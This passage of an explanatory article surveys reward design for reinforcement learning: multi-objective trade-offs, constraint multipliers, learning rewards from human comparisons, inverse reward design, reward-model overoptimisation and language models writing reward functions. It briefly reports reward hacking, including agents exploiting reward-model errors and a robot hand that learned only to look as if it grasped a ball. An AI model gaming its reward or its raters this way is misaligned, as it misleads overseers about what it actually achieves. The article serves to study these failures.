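The taxi company could set a limit instead of a weight. A limit of 3 hard brakes on every trip rules out the fast drive, so the middle drive is the quickest one allowed. If the limit is an average of 3 hard brakes per trip, a taxi can meet it by alternating between fast and slow drives. Its trips then average 25 minutes, a minute less than the middle drive, but half of its passengers get 6 hard brakes.

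Alternating or choosing at random fills in the dent in the Pareto front. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) shows that if policies may choose at random, the averages they can achieve form a shape with no dents, so weighted sums can reach the whole front. But random choice isn't always acceptable. In *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021), Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues point out that patients would object to a doctor who picked their medicine at random, and that people living below a reservoir would not want a policy with some chance of emptying it.

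The two limits differ in when the company applies its preference. It can average the outcomes of many trips and then judge the average, or judge each trip and then average the judgements. If *u* is the utility function, which turns a list of outcomes into a score, the two criteria are

utility of the average = *u*(average outcome)

average utility = average of *u*(outcome)

For a weighted sum they are identical. They come apart for curved preferences, such as the formula from an earlier section that subtracts the minutes and 0.3 times the square of the number of hard brakes:

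| | Middle drive every time | Fast and slow in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of the average | −28.7 | −27.7 |
| Average utility | −28.7 | −30.4 |

Hayes and colleagues use a commuter to illustrate the choice between the utility of the average outcome and the average utility. If the employer is flexible, early days make up for late ones, so the utility of the average is the right criterion. If the employer fines every late arrival, the right criterion is the average utility. The average utility also suits a passenger who takes one taxi ride and cares only about how that ride goes. Most multi-objective research has used the utility of the average, partly because many standard learning algorithms can't handle the average utility.

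### Learning a set of policies to choose from

If nobody knows yet how to trade off the objectives, the software can learn many policies, and someone can choose one later. The simplest method trains a separate policy for each of many weightings of them.

Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, tested this on a small game in which a submarine looks for treasure. More valuable treasures are further away and each step has a penalty, so every treasure is a different compromise between value and time. The front has ten options and curves inwards all along. They compared three methods, averaging over ten trials:

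| Method | Options found, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum, 11 weightings | 2 |
| Chebyshev formula, 11 weightings | 3 |
| Pareto Q-learning, one run | 9 |

The two options that the weighted sum found were the extremes, the nearest treasure and the most valuable one.

The Chebyshev formula measures how far an option falls short of an ideal point on each objective, multiplies each shortfall by a weight, and counts only the largest result. For the taxi, the ideal point is 20 minutes with no hard brakes. If a hard brake counts twice as much as a minute, the fast drive scores 12, the middle one 6 and the slow one 10. The lowest score is best, so the middle drive wins. The formula can therefore, in principle, find an option inside a dent, but in the submarine game most of the 11 weightings led to an option that another weighting had already found, or to none.

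Pareto Q-learning doesn't use weights. For each action in each situation, it keeps a table of the combinations of future returns that no other combination dominates. The table grows quickly, and Shah and Jeewa couldn't run the method on a somewhat larger game with three objectives. They had to train with 64 weightings instead, which produced at most 14 different options. The plain weighted sum found more of these options than the Chebyshev formula did. With the same spacing between weights, five objectives would need about 1,000 training runs.

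A single neural network can replace the separate runs. *MO-Playground* (2026) describes a network that takes a set of objective weights as input and outputs the parameters of a policy network for those weights. It learns policies for the whole range of weights in far less time than earlier methods, but it combines the objectives with a weighted sum, so it finds only convex fronts.

### One policy for many weightings

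In *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel (2026) train a single policy that takes the weighting as an input. During training, the agent acts only on the main weighting, the one its designer cares about most. The software stores each reward term separately, as Freitag and colleagues' two-stage method does. When the agent learns from a stored step, the software uses the main weighting about half the time. Otherwise it multiplies the weights by random factors between a quarter and four, recalculates the reward, and gives the agent the new weights. One minute of driving can therefore teach the taxi something about both hurried and nervous passengers.

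Nauman and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether this helps with the original goal. Across 23 simulated control tasks, it improved performance under the main weighting by about 10%. Small networks didn't benefit, and performance fell when the agent didn't know which weighting applied.

The policy could also be adjusted after training. On three tasks, the researchers changed its input to call for a different running speed, standing height or penalty on effort. The average score on these new goals was 0.58, compared with 0.26 for an agent trained on the main reward alone. The adjustable agent did worse the further the new goal was from the main one, because it had little relevant experience. A taxi that had always driven gently would have few examples of fast driving to learn from.

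Adjustable policies suit preferences that change from day to day. *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a robot that should move fast when it has plenty of energy and carefully when it doesn't.

### Limits enforced by a changing price

Some objectives are requirements, such as a legal maximum for emissions. As an earlier section showed, a limit on an average can conflict with the axioms behind a single reward. Engineers can enforce one with a multiplier, written λ (lambda), which works like a weight that the software adjusts during training. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a learned price for breaking the limit. For a limit of three hard brakes on average, the taxi minimises

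minutes + λ × hard brakes

and the software regularly updates the multiplier:

new λ = λ + η × (hard brakes − 3), but never below 0

Here η (eta) sets the size of the adjustment. The price rises while the taxi exceeds the limit and falls while it has room to spare. Suppose η is 0.2 and the taxi learns the best drive for each price before the next update:

| Round | λ | Drive | Hard brakes minus limit |
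|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Fast | +3 |
| 2 | 0.6 | Fast | +3 |
| 3 | 1.2 | Fast | +3 |
| 4 | 1.8 | Slow | −3 |
| 5 | 1.2 | Fast | +3 |
| 6 | 1.8 | Slow | −3 |

From round 3 on, the taxi switches back and forth. Averaged over these rounds, it meets the limit in 25 minutes, which is the best possible result. But if training stops at round 5, the taxi always exceeds the limit, and if training stops at round 6, the taxi is slower than necessary.

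Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, reduced these swings with a technique from control engineering. The basic update responds only to accumulated violations. Theirs also responds to the size of the current violation and how fast it is changing, so the penalty can start to fall before the agent overshoots. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, tried a similar correction on a small mathematical problem whose trade-off curve has a dent. No fixed penalty can solve that problem, and the basic update never settles, but the corrected update found the right answer for every limit they tested.

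Ramirez and colleagues also argue that limits are easier to set than weights. In one example, a neural network had to have at least half of its connections removed. Finding a suitable fixed penalty took seven full training runs, while using a multiplier took one. In another, a classifier had to assign an average probability of at least 70% to one category. None of 20 penalties, spread over six orders of magnitude, came within a percentage point of the target. With the same 20 numbers as values of η, the multiplier method hit the target 15 times. It reached 84% accuracy, against 74% for the penalty that came closest to the target, and each run took about 5% longer. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a good penalty. Neither example involves an agent acting in an environment.

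There is some evidence from reinforcement learning too. In *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024), an agent had to follow the demand for power while keeping two temperatures within safe limits. At first it followed demand closely but broke the limits. As the multipliers rose, it learned to stay within the limits and meet demand when it could. It broke the limits less than agents with fixed multipliers. But *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) cautions that results depend heavily on the multiplier and that there is little evidence about how well automatic updates work.

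Outsiders can also check a limit more easily than a weight. If a company raises its limit from three hard brakes to four, anyone can see that it has relaxed the requirement, whereas lowering a weight looks like routine tuning. Ramirez and colleagues recommend limits for requirements and penalties for preferences. A policy that stays within a limit throughout training may still exceed it on unfamiliar roads.

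### Putting one objective first

A strict priority order, called lexicographic, ranks policies by the most important objective and uses the next one only to break ties. Few people want a priority that strict. If the taxi company puts smoothness first, it gets the slow drive, and would still get it if the drive took three hours.

A threshold makes the order more reasonable. The taxi must first brake hard no more than three times, and then it minimises time, which gives the middle drive. To follow this order, an agent predicts the total for each objective after each possible action, discards the actions that would exceed the threshold, and chooses the remaining action with the shortest predicted time.

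*A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows that this procedure can go wrong when chance affects what happens next and the thresholds apply to averages. Suppose a taxi must keep its average number of hard brakes per trip below a limit, and heavy traffic has already made it brake hard four times on this trip. Whether a fifth would break the limit depends on how smoothly the taxi drives on quiet days, which it cannot learn from anything it observes on this trip. A series of decisions that each look right can therefore produce the wrong policy.

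### Tests that a trajectory passes or fails

Yu, Wu and Ke (2025), in *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control*, borrow a common software engineering practice for agents: writing tests before the program. The designer writes two kinds of tests instead of setting weights. Pass-fail tests define success for a whole trajectory, and indicative tests measure progress with a number. For the taxi, a pass-fail test could be "at most 3 hard brakes", and the matching indicative test would count the hard brakes.

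The software turns the tests into a reward by comparing pairs of trajectories according to fixed rules:

1. If both pass every test, they tie.
2. Otherwise, the one that passes more tests wins.
3. If they pass the same number, the software goes through the tests from hardest to easiest, judged by past pass rates, and the first test that only one of them passes decides.
4. If they pass exactly the same tests, the indicative tests decide, starting with the one on which the agent has made the least progress.

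One neural network learns to give the winner of each comparison a higher score, based on the indicative tests. A second network divides that score among the steps of the trajectory, and an ordinary learning algorithm uses each step's share as its reward. As the agent improves, the software makes new comparisons and updates both networks.

Yu and colleagues tested the method on the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated robots. In the Walker-Run task, a two-legged robot must run at a speed of 8 while keeping its body upright and at least 1.2 high. The suite's own reward multiplies a posture score by a speed score, and height counts three times as much as uprightness in the posture score. The table compares that reward with two versions of the test-driven method, which differ only in how they stabilise the scoring network's training.

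| Measurement | Target | Suite's reward | Tests, version 1 | Tests, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprightness | at least 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Height | at least 1.2 | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.26 |
| Speed | at least 8 | 6.80 | 6.78 | 6.45 |

With the suite's reward, the robot stood straighter than it had to and ran too low. With the tests, it stood less straight, though still straight enough, and met the height target. None of the agents reached the target speed, but the one trained with the suite's reward was slightly faster than the others.

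On an easier task, standing still, all three agents met both targets. On two other running tasks, the test-driven agents were faster than the agent with the suite's reward. Their speeds were 9.56 and 9.88 against 9.44 for a robot cheetah, and 4.00 and 4.56 against 3.95 for a four-legged robot. The paper gives two different target speeds for each of these tasks, so it is unclear whether the cheetah met its target.

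Yu and colleagues could add a requirement without rebalancing any weights. When they added a test for a maximum height of at least 1.5, the running robot learned to jump as it ran. Choosing the thresholds still involves trade-offs. With a target speed of 8, raising the required uprightness from 0.9 to 0.99 reduced the robot's speed from 7.34 to 5.55. With a target speed of 2, most of the agents ran at about 2, because they gained nothing by going faster.

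With this method, the agents learned more slowly at first because they had to learn the reward as well as the task. With a different learning algorithm, the tests worked about as well as the suite's reward on some tasks and much worse on others. Yu and colleagues prove that training brings a policy closer to passing every test if the score always rises as trajectories get closer to passing, but their comparison rules only approximate that closeness.

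The second rule could be dangerous in a taxi. Suppose the tests are no collision, at most three hard brakes and at most 30 minutes. A trip that ends in a collision but passes the other two tests ranks above a collision-free trip that fails both. This matters whenever the agent can't yet pass every test, as in Walker-Run. Yu and colleagues say that designers can change the order of the rules, and a taxi company would have to put the collision test first.

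### Rules about what happens when

Some goals require events to happen in a certain order, such as picking up the passenger before driving to the destination, and others forbid an event entirely, such as entering a closed road. Temporal logic is a formal language for writing such goals as rules, with operators like "always", "eventually" and "until". Software can translate a rule into an automaton, a simple device that records which parts of the task are complete. The cleaning robot from an earlier section, which had to vacuum one room and mop the other, could use an automaton to remember whether it had finished the first job.

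The obvious reward for a rule of this kind, a point for satisfying all of it, is very sparse. *Reinforcement Learning Agent Training with Goals for Real World Tasks* lets users write goals in language close to ordinary English, translates them into temporal logic, and uses the automaton to produce a dense reward. *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (2026) trains an agent that can't see the automaton to estimate its own progress through the rule.

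### Agents that need rewards after training

An ordinary agent with a fixed policy doesn't need rewards after training. In *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, Vamplew and Foale (2026) noticed that many multi-objective agents still do. If the utility function isn't a weighted sum, the best action can depend on the rewards so far, such as how many times a taxi has already braked hard.

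In one example, an agent serves two objectives and its score is the lower of their two totals. The first step gives 4 points to one objective, chosen at random, and the agent then decides which objective gets another 4. If the agent saw the first reward, it gives the points to the other objective and always scores 4. If it didn't, it has to guess, so it scores 0 half the time and averages 2.

Counting hard brakes is easy, but other rewards need equipment that exists only in the laboratory. Researchers have used thermal cameras and motion-capture sensors to train robots to fold clothes and handle liquids, but a customer's home won't have these devices. Vamplew and Foale suggest training a model to predict the rewards and using its predictions instead. In the example, however, the model can only predict the average of the first reward, 2 points for each objective, so the agent still has to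 guess. If a safer option gives both objectives 3 points, an agent without access to the real rewards should take it. The designer should therefore train the agent with the predicted rewards from the start.

The problem doesn't arise if the environment is deterministic or if all the rewards come at the end. With some learning algorithms, however, the agent needs the running total even in a deterministic environment.

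### Who makes the final choice?

Even if the objectives are kept separate, somebody eventually has to make the trade-off. A limit of two hard brakes per trip gives the company the slow drive, a limit of three gives the middle one, and a limit of six gives the fast one. The limit determines the result as much as any weight would, but people who know nothing about reinforcement learning can discuss the limit.

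Hayes and colleagues think this is a major advantage. An engineer who picks weights for a reservoir is guessing how its owners value electricity, irrigation and flood protection. With a set of policies and their predicted results, a local council or government could make that decision itself. Hayes and colleagues also give an example of how separate objectives help to explain mistakes. If a robot with a single reward breaks a vase, it can report only that swerving would have lowered its expected return by 3.451. A robot with separate objectives can report that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by half a percentage point. Its owner can then disagree with the estimate or with the priority.

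None of these methods covers an attribute that nobody has listed. Hayes and colleagues imagine an agent that controls traffic in part of a city, with total pollution as one of its objectives. The planners choose a policy, look at a map of its effects, and find that much of the pollution is around a school. They then have to split the objective into pollution across the whole area and pollution in sensitive places, and retrain the agent. They could not have found the problem from the predicted results alone, which gave only one pollution figure for each policy.

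## Can the reward be learned from people?

The city planners in the previous section noticed the fault in their objectives only when they saw its effects on a map. People can often recognise good behaviour even when they cannot write down what makes it good. Researchers have therefore tried to infer the reward from what people do, from which of two results they prefer, and from the rewards that designers write. Many of these methods train a reward model to predict how people would judge behaviour, then use its predictions as the agent's reward.

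### Learning from demonstrations

An experienced taxi driver may drive well without being able to say how many extra minutes of travel are worth accepting to avoid one hard brake. Inverse reinforcement learning uses the driver's trips to infer a reward that would explain them.

Many rewards can explain the same trips. Suppose the driver always takes the slow drive, which lasts 30 minutes and has no hard brakes, over the middle one (26 minutes, three hard brakes) and the fast one (20 minutes, six). If the reward deducts 1 point per minute and *w* points per hard brake, every *w* above 5/3 fits. We can't tell from these trips whether a hard brake is as bad as two extra minutes or two hundred. A reward of zero for everything also fits, because it makes all three drives equally good.

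Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe several ways to choose among the candidates. An early method picks the reward under which the demonstrations beat all other behaviour by the widest margin. A later one, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, assumes that people usually choose the better option but sometimes don't:

probability of a trajectory = exp(return) / Z

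Here exp(x) means e^x, and Z is the sum of exp(return) over all possible trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the driver takes the slow drive eight times out of ten and each of the others once, the best-fitting *w* is about 2. That value predicts the slow drive 79% of the time and each of the others just under 11%. The two exceptions make the estimate possible because they show how close the alternatives are. A large environment has too many trajectories to add up, so the software estimates Z from a sample.

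These methods can produce a badly wrong reward if they assume the wrong form for it. Suppose the driver always takes the middle drive, and the software fits a weighted sum in which both weights can take any value. It could give 1 point for each minute and 1.5 points for each hard brake, which would make longer trips and more hard braking count as better. These weights fit the driver's choice perfectly, since the fast drive scores 29, the middle one 30.5 and the slow one 30.

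Mistakes cause a similar problem. A driver who takes a slow road may value comfort or may not know about the faster road. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in 2018 that we can't use behaviour alone to separate people's preferences from their errors, even if we favour simple explanations.

### Learning from comparisons

Some tasks are too hard for people to demonstrate, such as controlling a robot with many joints and a body unlike ours. But people can still watch two attempts and say which is better. To turn such answers into a reward, researchers usually use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

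P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

R_A and R_B are the returns of the two attempts. If *w* is 2, the slow drive has a return of −30 and the middle one −32, so the formula predicts that people prefer the slow drive with a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or 88%. During training, if 88% of passengers choose the slow drive, the software adjusts the reward model until the slow drive's return is about 2 higher than the middle one's. The prediction depends only on the difference between the returns, just as the gap between two chess players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

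*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) made this practical for large neural networks. While the agent learns from the current reward model, people compare pairs of one- to two-second clips of its behaviour, and the reward model learns from their answers. The system trains three reward models and shows people the pairs on which the models' predictions differ most. It also assumes that people answer at random 10% of the time, because they sometimes get even obvious comparisons wrong.

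The first experiments used tasks that already had a reward function, which the researchers hid from the agent. On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match agents trained on the real reward. Seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons, agents learned a lot on most of them, but the *Q\*bert* agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game *Enduro*, the agent did better than one trained with the same algorithm on the real score. An agent exploring at random rarely overtakes a car, but the raters also rewarded progress towards overtaking.

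Christiano and colleagues then taught a one-legged simulated robot to do backflips, for which no reward function existed. The training required 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

The timing of people's answers matters. In one test, the reward model learned only from comparisons collected at the start of training. On the table-tennis game *Pong*, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so rallies went on endlessly. The early clips showed only beginner play, so the reward model was unreliable for anything else.

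In 2022 OpenAI used the same approach for InstructGPT, a language model that follows instructions. People ranked the model's answers, and OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings. It then used reinforcement learning to train the language model to give answers that the reward model scored higher. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has become a standard part of training language models.

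The Bradley–Terry formula assumes that people judge a clip by the rewards in it, which isn't always true. Suppose one clip shows a taxi standing still near its destination for no reason, and another of equal length shows a taxi driving sensibly but far from its destination. If the reward deducts points only for time, both clips get the same total, but most people would prefer the second. In 2022, Knox and others proposed scoring each clip by how far its actions fall short of the best ones available. According to Yu, Wan and colleagues, this may predict real preferences better. Other versions give more weight to critical moments or let people say how strong their preference is.

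### Treating the designer's reward as a clue

A reward function written by a designer is evidence about the designer's goal. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) suggests that an agent should trust this evidence only in the kinds of situation the designer had in mind.

In the paper's main example, a designer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. She tests her reward on maps with grass and dirt paths. The robot later encounters lava, which she never considered. If it follows her reward literally, it may drive into it.

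Inverse reward design assumes that Alice probably chose a reward that works well in her tests:

P(written reward | true goal) ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour it produces in the tests)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and a higher β means a more competent designer. The agent uses Bayes' rule to work out how likely each possible goal is, given what Alice wrote. Her tests contained grass, so the agent can learn something about how much she dislikes it. They contained no lava, so a goal that penalises lava heavily would have produced the same test behaviour as one that ignores it. Both goals remain as likely as they were before she wrote anything.

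The agent then has to act on this uncertainty. Suppose the target is worth 10 points and each step deducts 1. The direct route takes four steps and crosses one square of lava, while a detour takes eight.

| Possible value of lava | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | −14 | 2 |
| 0 | 6 | 2 |
| +20 | 26 | 2 |
| Average | 6 | 2 |

An agent that maximises average reward takes the direct route, as if it had no uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the agent maximise worst-case reward, so it takes the detour.

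"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method on simulated maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps also had 5% lava. When the agent could identify each type of terrain directly, the method reliably kept it out of the lava. In a harder version, the agent received only 50 numbers for each square and had no label for lava. It still avoided lava when the reward used those numbers directly. When the reward instead used a classifier trained only on dirt, grass and targets, every method did worse, because the classifier sometimes classified lava as a target.

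The method also helped when two measurements that had always matched began to differ. In another test, lava produced the same reading as the target on one sensor and the same reading as grass on the other. The cautious agent went to a real target, which both sensors identified as a target.

The drawback of this caution is that the agent would also avoid a pot of gold if Alice had never mentioned gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be important. Their experiments used simulated designers, small maps and rewards that were weighted sums. A taxi company would find it harder to decide which situations count as new. For example, its designer may have tested the reward on wet roads and on dark roads, but not on roads that were both wet and dark.

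### Writing one reward per environment

*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) uses the same idea to make the designer's job easier. Designers usually look for one reward that works in every test environment, but a change that fixes one environment often breaks another. With this method, they write a separate reward for each environment, and software infers a common goal from all of them.

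For example, suppose a designer wants the slow drive in the taxi's home town. In a second town, the choice is between 20 minutes with two hard brakes and 26 minutes with none, and the designer wants the faster trip. A weight of 10 on hard braking works only in the first town, and a weight of 0.5 works only in the second. The preference in the first town requires *w* to be above 5/3, and the preference in the second requires it to be below 3, so any weight between those values works in both towns.

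Ratner and colleagues tested the method with 30 people on grid maps and 60 people on a simulated robot arm, which had to move around a person, a vase and a table. Participants adjusted the weights with sliders. On average, working on one environment at a time took 51.4% less time. The resulting rewards also had 69.8% less regret in new environments, where regret is the gap between the robot's return and the best possible return. Participants found the method much easier to use.

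In further experiments, the advantage was largest when each environment contained three or four of the five types of terrain. It disappeared when every environment contained all five, because the designer then had to balance all of them each time anyway. With three, seven or nine environments instead of five, the rewards were still better, but the time saved was no longer significant.

The experiments also showed a trade-off related to the problem with demonstrations. If many rewards produce the right behaviour in an environment, one of them is easy to find but reveals little about the goal.

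However, the software showed participants the correct path, and they adjusted the weights until the robot followed it. A real designer would first have to decide which path the robot should take.

### Over-optimising a reward model

A reward model is itself a proxy, so an agent can exploit its errors. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this in language models. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimised a language model against each smaller model and checked its answers with the gold model.

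The smaller model's score kept rising. The gold score rose at first and then fell.

Gao and colleagues optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, called best-of-*n*, has the language model write *n* answers and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. They measured how far the new answers had moved from the original model's typical answers using a statistic called KL divergence. If *d* is the square root of that divergence, the gold scores follow these curves:

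best-of-*n*: gold score = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: gold score = *d*(α − β log *d*)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the gold score for best-of-*n* would peak at 1.25 with about 1,400 answers to choose from and fall to 1.16 with 60,000. Gao and colleagues worked out the best-of-*n* formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

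The gold score probably falls because optimisation leads to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, longer answers may have been better throughout the training data, so the model keeps rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. Random errors in the reward model can't easily explain the fall on their own, because under simple assumptions about those errors, stronger optimisation would bring smaller and smaller gains but no losses.

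Larger reward models and more comparisons both reduced the problem. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Penalising the language model for moving away from its original answers, a common safeguard, had the same effect as stopping training early, though this may depend on the training settings.

Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on people's comparisons, but this doesn't solve the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning fits these methods too. Correcting for answer length didn't stop the decline and may have made it worse.

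Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. Their theory predicts that

best possible gain ∝ √min(log *M*, *K*)

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence the designer allows. Beyond a *K* of roughly log *M*, more optimisation brings no further benefit and risks exploiting the reward model's errors. The logarithm makes extra data surprisingly weak. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log *M*, which raises the best possible gain by only about 41%.

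The experiments tested the predicted effect of data using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. But a curve proportional to log *M*, without the square root, fitted almost as well, so the results are stronger evidence that the gain grows slowly than that this exact formula is right. As in the earlier study, a large reward model stood in for people.

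### Reward models that watch robots

A robot working in a kitchen gets no automatic score, so researchers have often had to label each attempt by hand. In 2026, several teams released general-purpose reward models that take a video of a robot and its instructions as input and rate how well the robot did.

Most robot videos show successes, so Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, had to create examples of failure. They changed the instructions, so that a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failed attempt to clean the pot. They also cut videos short, before the robot finished. Their test has 2,831 videos from 14 types of robot, each with a human-checked progress score from 1 to 5. Their best model was off by 0.67 points on average, compared with 0.69 for OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and 0.85 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The last two are general-purpose models from 2025,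 and newer ones may do better. Accuracy also varied widely, and their best model's average error was 1.39 on videos of one two-armed robot.

Lee and colleagues then used the scores to train a real robot arm, and measured success over 20 attempts at each task.

| Source of reward | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
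| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) added comparisons between attempts. When a robot drops a marker halfway through a task, it is easier to say that a successful attempt was better than to say how much progress the robot made. The model learned from over a million recordings, including many failures, with comparisons generated automatically by software. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means that the model ranks all attempts at a task correctly, it scored 0.64, compared with 0.50 for the best RoboReward model and 0.31 for Robometer without the comparisons and failed attempts.

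The better ranking also led to better training. A robot arm's success rate on one task rose from 20% to 85% with Robometer and to 55% with RoboReward, which often gave the top score for picking up the wrong object.

A single score at the end of a task is a sparse reward. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a growing number of reward models that give feedback during the task instead. Spotting the moment of failure is much harder than judging the whole attempt. The reward model in *FLORA* (2026) finds 53.3% of the steps at which a robot fails, compared with at most 11.7% for the other models compared, but it also flags about 11% of normal steps. If one step in twenty were a failure, about four out of five of its warnings would be false.

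These models may also be measuring the wrong thing. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) describes a robot that sweeps a rag across a table but leaves the stain. A reward model that relies on movement, elapsed time or similarity to successful videos would still raise the robot's score. To detect such mistakes, the paper introduces a test with 1,117 videos of real robots, including natural failures and recoveries. Earlier tests mostly lacked examples that could reveal these mistakes, so good results on them may overstate how reliable the models are.

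### What people can't see or agree on

The main objection to learning rewards from people is that raters judge only what they can see and disagree with each other. A better reward model doesn't help with either problem, because even a perfect one would reproduce the raters' judgements.

The robot tasks in the 2017 experiments originally penalised large forces in the joints, but Christiano and colleagues removed the penalties because raters couldn't see those forces in a video. The good results therefore don't show that people can teach a robot to move gently. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand from the same research that learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball. Their own experiments couldn't measure this kind of error, because the gold model's judgements were correct by definition.

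One reply is that the designer could show raters more, such as a display of the joint forces, a second camera, or a longer clip. For written work, raters can follow a rubric, which a later section covers. But the designer has to know what is missing, just as they would have to know what to include in a hand-written reward. Another proposal is to train AI systems to help people evaluate behaviour too complex for them to judge alone. Gao and colleagues call reinforcement learning from human feedback a first step in that direction, but note that the approach has theoretical limits.

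The objection about disagreement is easier to answer when the disagreement comes from carelessness, because random mistakes average out as the number of comparisons grows. In Aouad and colleagues' experiments, adding noise that changed a third of the labels left the relationship between data and performance much the same. On most Atari games, human raters did about as well as, or slightly worse than, artificial raters that never made mistakes. The designer can also use the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient to check how closely a reward's ranking of trajectories matches a person's.

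When raters have a lasting disagreement, more data only makes the reward model more certain of the majority's preference. Suppose 60% of a taxi company's raters are usually in a hurry and rank the fast drive first, the middle one second and the slow one last, while the other 40% rank them in the opposite order. The Bradley–Terry formula treats the minority's answers as noise, so the reward model gives the fast drive the highest score. The taxi then takes the fast drive every time, and 40% of the raters get the drive they like least.

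If the reward model has data on who is riding, it can learn a separate preference for each passenger. That doesn't help when a passenger and a cyclist on the same street want different things from the same manoeuvre, and the company has to decide how many of its raters should be cyclists. In the example, changing the share of hurried raters from 60% to 40% would switch the taxi from the fast drive to the slow one. When the reward is learned from people, the designer doesn't choose *w* directly, but the choice of raters can influence the result just as much.

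## Can a language model write the reward function?

A reward model trained on people's judgements is a neural network, so its designer can't read it to find out what it rewards. A hand-written reward is a program that a designer can read and edit, but getting it right usually takes many rounds of trial and error. Since 2023, researchers have been using language models to do that work.

Language models are good at writing reward functions. Judging the agents trained on those rewards is harder, and the methods differ most in how they do it.

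### One round of the loop

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, describes a loop that most of these methods share. A language model reads a description of the task and information about the simulator, often its source code, with any existing reward removed, then writes several reward functions as short Python programs. Software checks that the programs run and trains an agent on each one. The model then receives a report on the results and writes the next batch.

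The paper describes one round of Eureka, the best-known method, on a task in which a simulated robot arm has to press a button. The language model wrote eight reward functions, all of which ran without errors, and each was used to train an agent for a million steps. The best agent succeeded 89% of the time and the worst never succeeded, so a designer who had asked for only one reward function could easily have received a useless one.

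Eureka kept the best reward and dropped the other seven. It then showed the language model how each term of that reward, such as the terms for reaching and pressing the button, had changed during training. The model used this record to find specific problems and write a revised reward for the next round. For example, if the reaching term rises while the pressing term stays at zero, the arm is probably hovering next to the button.

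### Eureka and Text2Reward

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) tested the method with OpenAI's GPT-4 on 29 simulated robot tasks that already had expert-written rewards. Eureka's rewards did at least as well as the experts' on 24 of the tasks (83%), with an average improvement of 52%. The result is more impressive because the learning algorithm's settings suited the experts' rewards. But Eureka could try up to 400 rewards per task, in five separate runs of five rounds with 16 candidates each, and check every one against the task metric, which few human designers can do.

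When the language model saw only the task metric, without the reports on individual reward terms, the average score on the nine tasks tested fell by 28.6%. When Eureka started from the experts' rewards, it improved on them. Ma and colleagues suspect that human designers usually know which quantities matter but are worse at combining them.

In *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), a language model wrote one reward at a time. Without human comments, its rewards did about as well as expert-written ones, or better, on 13 of 17 manipulation tasks. A person could then watch a video of the trained agent and type a comment. A four-legged robot told to lie down ended up upside down, and one comment corrected it. On a block-stacking task, two rounds of comments raised the success rate from zero to nearly 100% in the best cases.

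A person can manage to comment on one video, but a single run of Eureka produces 80 agents. Eureka can rank them automatically only because each simulation comes with a task metric. It searches for the reward whose agent scores highest on that metric, which is the problem Singh and colleagues posed in 2009.

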